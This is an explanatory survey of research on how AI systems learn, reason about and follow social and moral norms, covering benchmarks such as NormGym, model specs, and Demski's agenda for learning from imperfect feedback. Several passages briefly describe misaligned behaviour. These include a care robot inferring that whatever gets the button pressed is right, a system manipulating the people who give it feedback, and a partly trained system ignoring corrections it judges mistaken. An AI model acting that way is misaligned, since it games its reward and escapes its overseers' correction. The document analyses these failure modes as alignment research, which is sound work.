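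Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that Delphi had deeper problems than silly answers. It mixed moral judgements with other kinds, such as health advice when it called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy. It also relied on averaging people's opinions, whereas people develop their ethics by arguing and by dissenting from majority views. Above all, it turned a description of opinions into a verdict. If 60% of people think an act is acceptable and 40% don't, a survey would report both figures, but a system that always gives the most likely answer would say "it's okay" every time.

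Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of what people judge, and say they don't necessarily endorse its judgements. They accept that their crowdworkers, mostly educated white Americans, may share prejudices, and suggest correcting such a model with principles of justice, as in Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Talat and colleagues' claim that a model that generates moral judgements can't avoid being normative seems too strong, because a system could print "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong", which is an external statement in Hart's sense. But Delphi printed "it's wrong", which is how people express their own judgements, so the criticism of Delphi itself was fair.

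Later models became very good at predicting what people approve of. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compared models' estimates with 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate 37 kinds of behaviour are in 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview. Each person rated 50 of the combinations from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average ratings were more accurate than any one person's own ratings. Among models the study tested in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of the people, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

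The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average while the people gave their own ratings. Someone who knows that most people dislike singing on buses, but doesn't mind it herself, would score badly despite knowing the norm. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly estimating a shared standard. It would have been fairer to ask the people to predict the average too. Still, GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings, which is impressive however well individuals do. It made some odd mistakes, such as rating reading in church 2.7 when people rated it 6.4. Different models tended to make the same mistakes, so consulting several wouldn't remove them.

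A model that gives the right answer about a value may not act on it, much like the children who said they should share their stickers but didn't. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models how far they agreed with 56 values in 132 settings, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. GPT-4o-mini's choice contradicted its stated view in 1,144 cases (15%). The score for agreement between its views and choices was only 0.56 out of 1, apparently because the score leaves out the many cases in which the model endorsed a value and then acted on it. The models chose actions only by answering multiple-choice questions, so they might be more or less consistent when carrying out real tasks.

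### Reasoning with obligations

If norms were harder to reason about than facts, models should make more mistakes with "must" and "may" than with "certain" and "possible". Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with inferences of the same form. One goes from "it is not mandatory to take a shower every day" to "it is acceptable not to", and its counterpart from "it is not certain that the economy will recover quickly" to "it might not". They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Phi-4. GPT-4o had the best overall results on obligations:

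| GPT-4o's accuracy | Obligation and permission | Certainty and possibility |
|---|---|---|
| One premise, no examples in the prompt | 84% | 94% |
| One premise, with examples | 97% | 92% |
| Two premises, no examples | 78% | 63% |
| Two premises, with examples | 92% | 84% |

Obligation problems were harder in only one row of the table, and even that comparison is uneven, because they included three disputed inference patterns with no counterpart among the problems they were compared with. In one of these, Ross's paradox, the models tended to accept the step from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie". Ozeki and colleagues counted this as a mistake, so a model could lose marks for following standard deontic logic.

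Most of the models also had trouble inferring permission from obligation, which axiom D makes valid. GPT-4o denied that "you must take care of your health" implies "you can choose to take care of your health", on the grounds that "can choose to" makes it sound optional. That is a reasonable reading of the English, so the item may test wording more than logic. A clearer fault is that content influenced judgements of validity, as it does in people. Without examples, GPT-4o got 94% of the one-premise obligation problems right when they agreed with common sense, but 72% when they contradicted it, for instance by supposing that nobody is obliged to care for their children.

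Some language models choose the wrong cases to check when looking for violations of a norm. In an example from *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the rule is that if it is sunny, the guard is obliged to unlock the door. The models could check "sunny", "rainy", "guard unlocking the door" and "guard leaving", but only "sunny" and "guard leaving" could reveal a violation. The larger of two gpt-oss models chose correctly. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B chose "sunny" and "guard unlocking the door", which repeat the words of the rule.

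The word "must" can itself mislead a model. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took everyday sentences that didn't describe obligations and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". GPT-4o classed 2% of the original sentences as obligations and 98% of the altered ones. People also reacted to the words, but less:

| Average rating, from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation) | People | GPT-4o |
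|---|---|---|
| Everyday situation, without the word | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday situation, with the word | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| Duty, without the word | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| Duty, with the word | 4.17 | 4.95 |

Park and colleagues mainly asked whether a sentence was "deontic", which arguably any sentence containing "must" is. The effect persisted when they asked instead whether the sentence described an obligation, or whether it required compliance in all cases. The third row may matter more than the second. GPT-4o hardly recognised a duty unless the sentence contained a word such as "must", so it could mistake advice about umbrellas for a rule and also miss a rule that wasn't phrased as one. Adding examples with explicit reasoning to the prompt reduced the bias.

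GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. Longer legal problems were still difficult in the spring of 2026. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks that require applying real American rules, including those on immigration and housing. The best model got 44.4% of the hardest tax calculations right. These calculations also require arithmetic and careful reading of long documents, so difficulty reasoning about obligations isn't the only reason for the low score.

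### Why researchers use silly rules

To test whether a model can learn a new norm, researchers need a norm it doesn't already know. If the hidden rule were that people queue in order of arrival, a model could pass by recalling it. Li and colleagues and Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, therefore invented "silly rules", which serve no practical purpose. Real communities have many such rules, about dress, greetings and polite words, and enforce them seriously. Wynn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that silly rules help keep a whole system of norms stable.

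Silly rules make the task harder in one respect, because they have no purpose to reason from. By contrast, a newcomer who sees residents with walking frames go first can guess that the rule spares people from standing in pain, and so that someone on crutches should go first too. A model's score on silly rules may therefore understate how well it would learn ordinary ones.

### Two hundred steps in a strange café

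NormGym, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, puts a newcomer into a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing shop, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and leaving. A hidden norm, one of 50, applies to everyone. It may put an area out of bounds, make agents visit a certain spot before sitting down, require the queue to zigzag, or reserve seats for agents with a particular shirt colour. Agents can always break the norm, but one that does is marked for one step with a red cross that everyone can see.

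The newcomer has 200 steps to learn, and after each it updates a written hypothesis about the norm. The researchers then freeze the hypothesis and test the newcomer in new episodes, on the same layout and on unseen ones. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. To succeed, the newcomer must finish its task without ever breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Success on the familiar layout | Success on new layouts |
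|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm in advance | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its tasks on the familiar layout if violations are ignored, so it had little trouble navigating. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than twice as often when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not finding the norm rather than from not following it. What the models did learn carried over well to new layouts.

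Fifty people each attempted two of the 25 norms, or about four attempts per norm, and the human score of 88% counts only the best attempt at each. The score shows that the norms are learnable, as Li and colleagues intended, but an average person might do worse.

The models' statements of the norm improved most after they were punished for breaking it themselves, less after they saw another agent punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Most of the improvement came in the first 50 steps, although later violations also provided evidence. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. During that time, other agents moved close to members of other groups 173 times without receiving the red cross that marked a violation, but the model gave up the belief only when it received a cross itself.

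Every violation in NormGym draws a cross, so a learner who knew this could have rejected the belief after one unpunished move. Even a learner who expected a cross for only one violation in twenty should have cut the odds of the belief by a factor of about 7,000 after 173 such moves. Oldenburg and Tan's Bayesian newcomer did learn from other agents' compliance, although it started with a list of possible rules. Most people in the NormGym study said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own violations.

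Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms to choose permitted actions and judge other agents' actions. Its success rate on the other 17 norms rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching other agents. A larger model might benefit more from the same training.

### Learning the rule and copying the rest

When someone breaks a norm, others more often stop talking to them than tell them they were wrong. Wynn and colleagues built a test around this kind of sanction. Three language models discuss difficult exam questions. Two of them already follow a norm about how to write, and they share their reasoning with the third, a newcomer, only if its message follows the norm too. Otherwise they reply "No response." The test uses 48 norms, such as including a dagger symbol, opening with the invented word "gramblix",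 or writing "drendal" instead of "and". Learning the norm helps the newcomer because its answers are more accurate when it sees the others' reasoning.

A newcomer that only kept a record of the last ten debates rarely followed the norm, even when it used a Claude Sonnet model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. The researchers then added a "normative module", a second model that rewrites the newcomer's draft to fit the community's norm. Some versions of the module first write out a guess at the norm, and one version compares accepted messages with rejected ones. Newcomers with these modules followed the norms much more often, but the results depended heavily on the norm and on the model inside the module. Modules that used Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for those that used Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 nano.

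Some of the failures had little to do with learning norms. Rules that require an exact number of repetitions, such as using "true" exactly twice, had a success rate of 17%, but keeping count is hard for a language model even when it has learned the rule. Other failures are harder to attribute to a separate difficulty like counting. With one module, Qwen3 8B opened with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when the norm required that word instead.

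The researchers then gave the other two models personal habits that nobody enforced. In one community, the norm required a certain symbol, while individual members also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". One module inferred that every message had to contain all four. In general, newcomers that followed the norm better also copied more habits. Modules that took into account which messages drew sanctions copied fewer habits, but still copied some.

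Copying everything can be a sensible precaution for a learner who isn't sure which part matters. To test whether this explained the results, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up much of that space, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback. The models mostly went on copying, and many didn't have room for both the norm and the answer. With Gemma 4 31B in the module, accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half.

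NormGym gave a more favourable result on the same question. When Li and colleagues gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook this habit for the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight norms. However, they used only norms that the model had already mastered. The feedback was also clearer, because a red cross shows exactly who did wrong and when, whereas a newcomer who gets "no response" has to work out which feature of a whole message was at fault.

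Neither study tested newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may well do better.

### Norms that developers write down

GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it was told the norm, and AI companies tell their models many norms in writing. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for how its models should behave. Anthropic calls its published principles for its Claude models a constitution. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says the constitution guides the models' behaviour and makes the values behind it more transparent.

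OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the new version drops much of the detailed style guidance and updates the "chain of command". OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The chain settles conflicts between instructions, as priorities do in defeasible deontic logic.

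Priorities don't help when no instruction applies. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This is plausible, because nobody can list every situation in advance. The drawback is that good judgement is harder for outsiders to check than obedience to a rule. OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, as 凤凰网 reports, and that it is looking for training methods that would help.

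Examples can show how to apply general values, but only if they are hard enough. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the spec's new examples have "overdetermined answers". If honesty, care and harm minimisation all favour the same reply, that reply would be right whichever value took priority, so a model can't learn from the example how to weigh them.

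Under the Spec, models should also follow relevant social norms by default. OpenAI can't write down the norms of every workplace and care home, so models have to discover them. Written guidance therefore still relies on models' ability to discover norms, which NormGym tests and which is much weaker than their ability to follow stated ones.

### When the rule is unjust

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the norm the newcomer was supposed to learn, which gave them an unusually good gold standard for knowledge of a group's norms. But their scoring rewards compliance with whatever the group enforces. Some of NormGym's norms reserve doors or seats for one social group. This is harmless when the groups are shirt colours in a simulated café, but a real community could enforce the same rule by race, and a newcomer could learn it from the same kinds of sanctions. A model could get a perfect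 score whether or not it could see anything wrong with the rule.

In such a community, the Spec's instruction to follow relevant social norms would conflict with its instruction to minimise harm. Most readers would say avoiding harm should come first, but they wouldn't have learned this from the community's sanctions. Training on moral opinions doesn't remove the problem, since the result depends on whose opinions are used. If someone had trained Delphi on the views of white Mississippians in 1950, it might have matched its annotators 92.8% of the time and still approved of segregated seats.

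## Learning when no feedback is fully reliable

A model that learns from people's moral opinions will go wrong when those opinions are wrong. Other kinds of feedback can mislead it too, because people break rules, punish the wrong person and write instructions that don't match what they mean. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski asks how a machine could learn norms if it can't treat any source as a gold standard.

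### The example of correct English

Demski's main example is language, where learners have three good sources of evidence about correct usage, none of them perfect. Children hear false starts and slips of the tongue, and later they read typos, so they have to learn that some of what people say and write is wrong. They can ask fluent speakers whether a sentence is correct, but fluent speakers sometimes misjudge. Grammar rules help, but linguists have never stated them all, and most children speak fluently before anyone teaches them one.

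Learners can also become better than their teachers. Speakers recognise mistakes more reliably than they avoid them, so they can correct themselves. A program that imitated human writing perfectly would reproduce people's spelling mistakes, and readers could tell that a program without those mistakes wrote better.

Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objects that language has no single correct standard. Newspapers and novels treat facts differently, and people who lay down rules of usage usually have a social or political aim. On this view, a program that wrote better than any human would meet many separate standards rather than approach one ideal. That seems right about language as a whole, but a newspaper can still fall short of its own standard, so Demski's point holds for each standard separately. Another reader suggested that rules fail mainly because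 languages keep changing. Demski answered that even if English stopped changing today, nobody could state all its rules.

The comparison with morality works less well. An editor can accept that another newspaper has a different house style, but a worker who thinks staff ought to knock before entering a bedroom doesn't usually think the rule applies only in homes that have adopted it.

### What the agenda asks for

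Demski's requirements fall into four groups:

- No feedback is perfect. The learner should be able to discount any label, rule or demonstration, to use feedback that the teacher is unsure about, and to change its mind about what the feedback meant.
- No loss function is perfect. Designers should never have to write down a final measure of success, either for the system's actions or for how well it learns values.
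- The system should learn at every level, including how to learn, and apply what it learns at one level to the others.
- People should be able to give feedback on how the system reached an answer as well as on the answer. No part of the system should be exempt, and the system should generalise from this feedback.

Current training is far from this. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, point out that language models typically get a single bit of feedback per attempt, such as whether an answer was right or which of two answers someone preferred. They study written comments, which carry more information than this and cost less than full demonstrations. A comment can criticise the reasoning behind an answer, but the model still has to work out what the comment means.

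### Weak evidence and misunderstood evidence

Suppose the newcomer at the care home has credence 0.2 that it is wrong to wake residents for breakfast, and a colleague tells her that it is. If she raised her credence to 1, no later evidence could lower it. Demski considers two methods that avoid this. In a Jeffrey update, she sets her credence to a chosen value, say 0.9. With virtual evidence, she instead chooses how strong the remark is as evidence and multiplies her odds accordingly. A credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, so if the remark multiplies her odds by 8, they become 2 to 1, a credence of about 0.67.

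The table also covers a second colleague, who thinks waking residents is probably fine. After his remark, she either sets her credence to 0.3 or divides her odds by 3.

| | Jeffrey update | Virtual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from 0.2, after the first colleague's remark | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Starting from 0.5, after the first colleague's remark | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Starting from 0.2, after both remarks | 0.3 | 0.4 |
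| Starting from 0.2, after both remarks in reverse order | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With Jeffrey updates, whoever speaks last determines the learner's credence, and what she believed before makes no difference. Virtual evidence avoids both problems. It is also easier for the teacher, who has to judge only how strong the evidence is, not what the learner should end up believing.

Now suppose she discovers that the first colleague calls everything "wrong" when he is hungry, and that he spoke just before lunch. Under either method she has recorded her new credence but not the reason for it, so she can't tell how much of the change to undo. Demski gives two other examples. People who call something "weird" may mean that it is unusual or bad. And a learner that stops distinguishing fruit from vegetables shouldn't lose everything it learned from labels that relied on that distinction.

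She could store the remark along with hypotheses about the colleague. Suppose that after lunch he calls wrong acts wrong with probability 0.8 and acceptable acts wrong with probability 0.1, but before lunch he calls either kind wrong half the time. The remark multiplies her odds that the act is wrong by 8 if he made it after lunch and by 1 if he made it before. If she learns that he made it before lunch, her credence goes back to 0.2. This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, but it works only because she had already considered that hunger might matter.

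Yablo's *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) develops a rule for a related problem, called "active conditioning". Ordinary conditionalisation leaves all probabilities conditional on the evidence unchanged. But a person who learns that something is true may also change her mind about what made it true, and active conditioning allows for that. The newcomer might learn that her colleague disapproved and also come to suspect that hunger was the reason. The rule would not determine which reasons she should suspect.

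Designers can't write a perfect loss function when feedback is imperfect. If the system has to learn what people's feedback means, they can't fix in advance a formula that turns it into a score.

### Learning to learn

Designers who can't write down human values can have a machine learn them, but they then need a rule for how it learns. That rule has to include assumptions about people's mistakes, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal which actions are mistakes. The machine could learn those assumptions from people too, but it would need another rule to do so. Demski thinks each step brings some benefit but leaves a new rule to specify.

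Demski proposes treating all the levels as one learning problem. A preference for simple hypotheses and a warning against manipulating the people who give feedback are both useful at nearly every level. Sharing such lessons across levels is essential because people can comment on only a few levels.

A critic of the proposal asked why a system should be able to handle feedback on the sixth level, for example, if nobody can give any. Demski compared this ability to Bayes' rule, which lets people update on any claim even though they observe only a few kinds of thing. The critic also argued that a crude training method can produce a system that interprets people more carefully than the method does. Developers could have the system fall back on a safe routine in unfamiliar situations, and extend the list of familiar ones as they fixed its mistakes. This is more practical than Demski's plan, as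 long as they notice the mistakes in time. Demski worries that a system slightly cleverer than any human, with slightly wrong values, could do subtle damage that nobody noticed.

Jérémy raises a more basic difficulty. If the system applies a preference for simplicity at every level, something has to correct that preference when it is wrong. If the system examines itself, the result will depend heavily on where it starts, and two such systems may reach different conclusions. Jérémy also rightly complains that the agenda never defines "process", "feedback" or "learning". Without definitions, it is hard to say whether any system meets the requirements. Demski describes the agenda as partly an attempt to find out what learning could mean here.

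### Why striking out a bad hypothesis isn't enough

Suppose residents press a button when they approve of what a care robot did. The robot's trainers want it to learn that an act is right if it is good for residents. But the rule "an act is right if it gets the button pressed" fits the feedback better, because it also predicts the presses that residents made by mistake. Collecting more presses will never produce evidence against this rule, so the trainers need some other way to tell the robot not to infer it from the feedback.

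A Bayesian learner allows them to strike out the hypothesis directly. Suppose it has four:

| An act is right if … | Before | After striking out the button hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| it is good for residents | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| it gets the button pressed | 0.2 | 0 |
| it gets residents to smile at the camera | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| it follows the written rules | 0.2 | 0.25 |

When the learner deletes the button hypothesis, which had probability 0.2, it divides the remaining probabilities by 0.8 so that they add up to 1. This raises the probability of the smile hypothesis, even though it makes the same mistake. Demski finds the same flaw in Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method whose hypotheses are computer programs. Deleting one program raises the probability of all the others, even those that begin with the same code. Trainers would have to find and delete every bad hypothesis themselves.

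One remedy is to add a second level of hypotheses about which first-level hypotheses are bad. One of these might be that any hypothesis equating rightness with a signal is bad. Deleting the button hypothesis would support it, and that would count against the smile hypothesis. But as Demski explains in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, second-level hypotheses can be just as bad, and the trainers can't correct them. A third level would have the same problem.

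Demski therefore wants hypotheses to judge one another and themselves. The learner's trust in a hypothesis could then depend on its existing trust in that same hypothesis. It is unclear how such a learner should update, and Demski suspects it would have to violate Bayes' rule. Learning theory offers little help, because its guarantees for Solomonoff induction cover predictions of observations, not feedback about hypotheses. One reader suggested a component that reads a log of the system's thoughts, corrects the system, and occasionally corrects itself. Demski agreed that this problem alone might not take years to solve, but thinks the solutions to the separate requirements may not be compatible.

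### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's first attempt to meet all the requirements at once uses quantilizers. An ordinary optimiser chooses the option with the highest score, which may be high only because the scoring is slightly wrong. A quantilizer is more cautious and chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a "safe distribution", which is a way of choosing at random that seldom leads to catastrophe, such as imitating what people usually do. A value function provides the scores.

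Suppose one in every 1,000 plans in the safe distribution is catastrophic. In the worst case, the catastrophic plans all get top scores, so a quantilizer that chooses at random from the best 10% has a 1% chance of picking one. In general, if a plan from the safe distribution is catastrophic with probability c, a quantilizer that chooses from the best fraction q has a risk of at most c/q.

In the recursive version, the quantilizer's options are programs. Each program contains an answer to the user's question, a value function, a safe distribution and a value of q. The procedure has five steps:

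1. Start with a pool of such programs.
2. Draw three at random, and take the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and q from the last.
3. Use these to run a quantilizer that selects a new program.
4. Repeat with programs selected in this way, until another round would no longer change how often each kind of program comes up.
5. Draw a program and use its answer.

The value functions score whole programs, including the value functions inside them, so the system learns what to value and how to learn it in the same process. If people object to an answer, a value function or a way of reasoning, the system reduces the probability of the starting pools that tend to lead to it.

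Demski checked this design against the requirements:

| Requirement | Demski's assessment |
|---|---|
| No perfect loss function | Largely met, since a quantilizer never fully trusts its value function |
| Learning at all levels | Largely met |
| Sharing between levels | Mostly met |
| Feedback on the process | Mostly met, since value functions can inspect other programs' code |
| Uncertain feedback | Missing, but easy to add |
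| No part exempt from feedback | Partly met |
| Reinterpretable feedback | Not met |

The system can't reinterpret earlier feedback if it later understands people better, because it turns each piece of feedback into a permanent update. Another weakness is that a malicious program in the starting pool could select successors that look harmless but contain subtle bugs. The malicious program would be gone by the later rounds, so feedback about those rounds wouldn't reach it.

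*Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020) revised the design. People now supply the value function and safe distribution for the first round, in which the system takes their feedback literally. In later rounds it also uses comments and context to work out what they meant. People can always correct the first round, and they can influence later rounds by marking down programs that tolerate some bad behaviour. Demski hoped the system would never stop taking feedback but could still completely reinterpret it, although these aims are in tension. In practice people would add feedback during training, and a partly trained system might ignore them on matters where it was sure they were mistaken.

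Repetition also weakens the safety guarantee. In the example, the first round's risk was at most 1%. If that round's results provide the safe distribution for the next, the limit rises to 10%, and a round later to 100%. The real risk could be lower, because each round might get better at recognising catastrophes, but Demski couldn't show that it would improve enough. A single bad value function, chosen by chance, could also corrupt every later round.

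Demski later suggested considering only programs close to the current one, and perhaps requiring each new program to halve the chance of catastrophe. But a program might answer almost every question as the current one does and still prefer successors with the opposite values. Demski came to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. That seems right, because the design depends on a safe distribution that nobody knows how to build.

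### Feedback as communication

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, starts from the fact that people choose their words to be understood. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020) illustrates this with a guessing game. In one version, Alice has a red triangle, a red circle or a blue square, and Bob has to guess which. She may say only "red", "blue" or "triangle". If she says "red", and Bob takes it literally, the two red objects are equally likely. But if Alice had the triangle, she would have said "triangle", so Bob should conclude that she has the circle.

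Let P₀(X | "M") be the probability of object X given the literal meaning of message M. Bob then improves his interpretation in steps:

Pₖ₊₁(X | "M") ∝ P("M" maximises Pₖ(X | "M"), given X) × P₀(X | "M")

At each step Bob asks which message would have given the true object the highest probability under his previous interpretation. For the triangle, "triangle" gives 1 and "red" gives ½, so Alice wouldn't have said "red". For the circle, "red" is the only message that gives more than 0. Another step changes nothing, so he can stop.

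The same reasoning helps with rules. If a manager says "no hot drinks in the lounge", the newcomer can infer that cold drinks are fine, because a manager who wanted to ban both would have said "no drinks".

People don't choose their words perfectly, so a machine would need a model of how they choose them. Wentworth suggests that the machine could treat even its own code as a message from its designers, and correct a bug by working out what they meant. If the code and the model of people were nearly right at the start, the machine could correct the remaining errors. But Wentworth acknowledges that this leaves the main problems of alignment unsolved, since the machine still needs a good enough model of people and some way to pick out their values.

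Demski replied that a system built on a model of communication might never get beyond that model. He thought it would be better to find out how a system could learn at every level, and then teach it about communication. Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was almost no theory of how a system could outgrow its first model. Demski conceded that Wentworth had begun to deal with reinterpretable feedback, a problem on which the work on recursive quantilizers had made almost no progress.

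Demski's later posts, collected in *Pointing at Normativity*, turn to meaning, agency and the nature of evidence. One idea is to model a learner as a betting market in which the prices are its probabilities and the traders are its hypotheses. People give feedback by adding their own traders, which can bet on any claim or cancel out another trader's bets. Feedback and hypotheses are then the same kind of thing, and either can count against the other. It is still unclear how such a system could ignore approval it got by manipulating people without also ignoring real corrections it mistook for manipulation.

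### Reflective equilibrium, step by step

Reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements, also leaves every judgement open to revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's remark that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality", so the judgements need not be about particular cases.

Critics have complained that the method is too vague to assess. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a procedure that a computer can run. A person has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The model takes as given which sentences follow from which. It scores each combination of commitments and theory:

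Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account is high if the theory implies her commitments and little else. Systematicity is high if a small number of principles imply many sentences. Faithfulness is high if she has kept the commitments she started with, and adding new ones doesn't lower it.

One of their cases fits a care worker with five commitments and two possible principles:

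| Staff ought to … | Implied by "always do what is safest"? | Implied by "always do what the resident chooses"? |
|---|---|---|
| lock up the medicines | Yes | Silent |
| stop Mr Hall from walking alone when he wants to | Yes | Denied |
| help a resident who has fallen and asks for help | Yes | Yes |
| let Mrs Bell eat cake against her doctor's advice | Denied | Yes |
| let residents choose their bedtimes | Silent | Yes |

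The worker accepts all five. Suppose each measure equals 1 − x², where x is how far she falls short on it. For account, x grows by 1/7 for each commitment that the theory denies or doesn't imply. For faithfulness, x grows by 1/7 for each starting commitment she has dropped or denied. For systematicity, x is 0 with one principle and 1/7 for the two-principle theory below. Implications of the theory that she doesn't accept also reduce account slightly, but they don't affect the sums in steps 3 and 4.

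1. She keeps her commitments and looks for the best theory. It has two principles: do what the resident chooses, and lock up the medicines.
2. She keeps the theory and adjusts her commitments to fit. She now denies that staff ought to stop Mr Hall, and accepts the principle about choice.
3. She reconsiders the theory. Dropping the principle about medicines raises systematicity, which adds 0.55 × 1/49, or about 0.011. It lowers account, which costs 0.35 × 1/49, or about 0.007. She drops it.
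4. She reconsiders her commitments. Giving up her view on the medicines restores the 0.007 and costs 0.10 × 3/49, or about 0.006, in faithfulness. She gives it up.
5. Further rounds change nothing, so she stops.

Her views are now perfectly coherent, but she no longer has an opinion on whether to lock up the medicines. Most people would say she has got worse. The model treats all her commitments as equally firm, but a real worker would be surer about the medicines than about any general principle. Beisbart and colleagues say weights for individual commitments would be easy to add, but they left them out for simplicity.

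The result also depends on the three weights in the formula. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, she would have kept her view on the medicines in step 4. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether they vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose them. Their model doesn't use a gold standard for judgements, but it relies on a fixed measure of success, which Demski's agenda is meant to avoid. A person could use reflective equilibrium to choose the weights, but she would already need weights to apply it.

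The procedure always ends, because no step lowers the score and the number of possible combinations is finite. However, it adjusts one half at a time, so it can stop at a combination that changing both halves at once would improve. Beisbart and colleagues tested how often this happens. With 500 random sets of starting commitments, the procedure reached the highest possible score 95% of the time, and in 75% of those cases the theory implied all the commitments and nothing else. When they kept the same four starting points and varied the weights at random 500 times, the figures were 88% and 65%. But the highest score depends on the person's starting commitments, so these figures don't measure whether her conclusions are correct.

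### Where people start and where they end up

A common objection to reflective equilibrium is that people who start with bad judgements will just make them coherent. The four cases that Beisbart and colleagues examined in detail allow a small test. In the care worker's terms, they come out as follows:

| Starting commitments | Final principle |
|---|---|
| Medicines, Mr Hall and falls | Always do what is safest |
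| The same three, plus "always do what the resident chooses" | Always do what is safest |
| All five | Either one, depending on chance |
| All five, except that she thinks staff ought not to let Mrs Bell eat the cake | Always do what is safest |

In the second case, the worker begins with a general principle that contradicts her view about Mr Hall, and the procedure makes her give up the principle. So the method can correct some starting commitments, including important ones. In the third case, two theories tie for the best score in step 1 and the program chooses between them at random, so two workers with identical judgements and weights can end up with opposite principles. In the fourth case, a different opinion about one slice of cake is enough to break the tie.

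Larger groups don't seem to overcome the problem. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community in which each member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how members deliberated, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria.

A defender could answer that learning facts also depends on a starting point. But people with different priors about the snack queue can watch the same queue, whereas the two workers have no such shared evidence in the model. They could add facts to the model, such as how often residents fall when they walk alone, but both principles are compatible with any number of falls. They could also count each other's judgements as evidence, which might bring their views closer, but each would first have to decide how far to trust the other.
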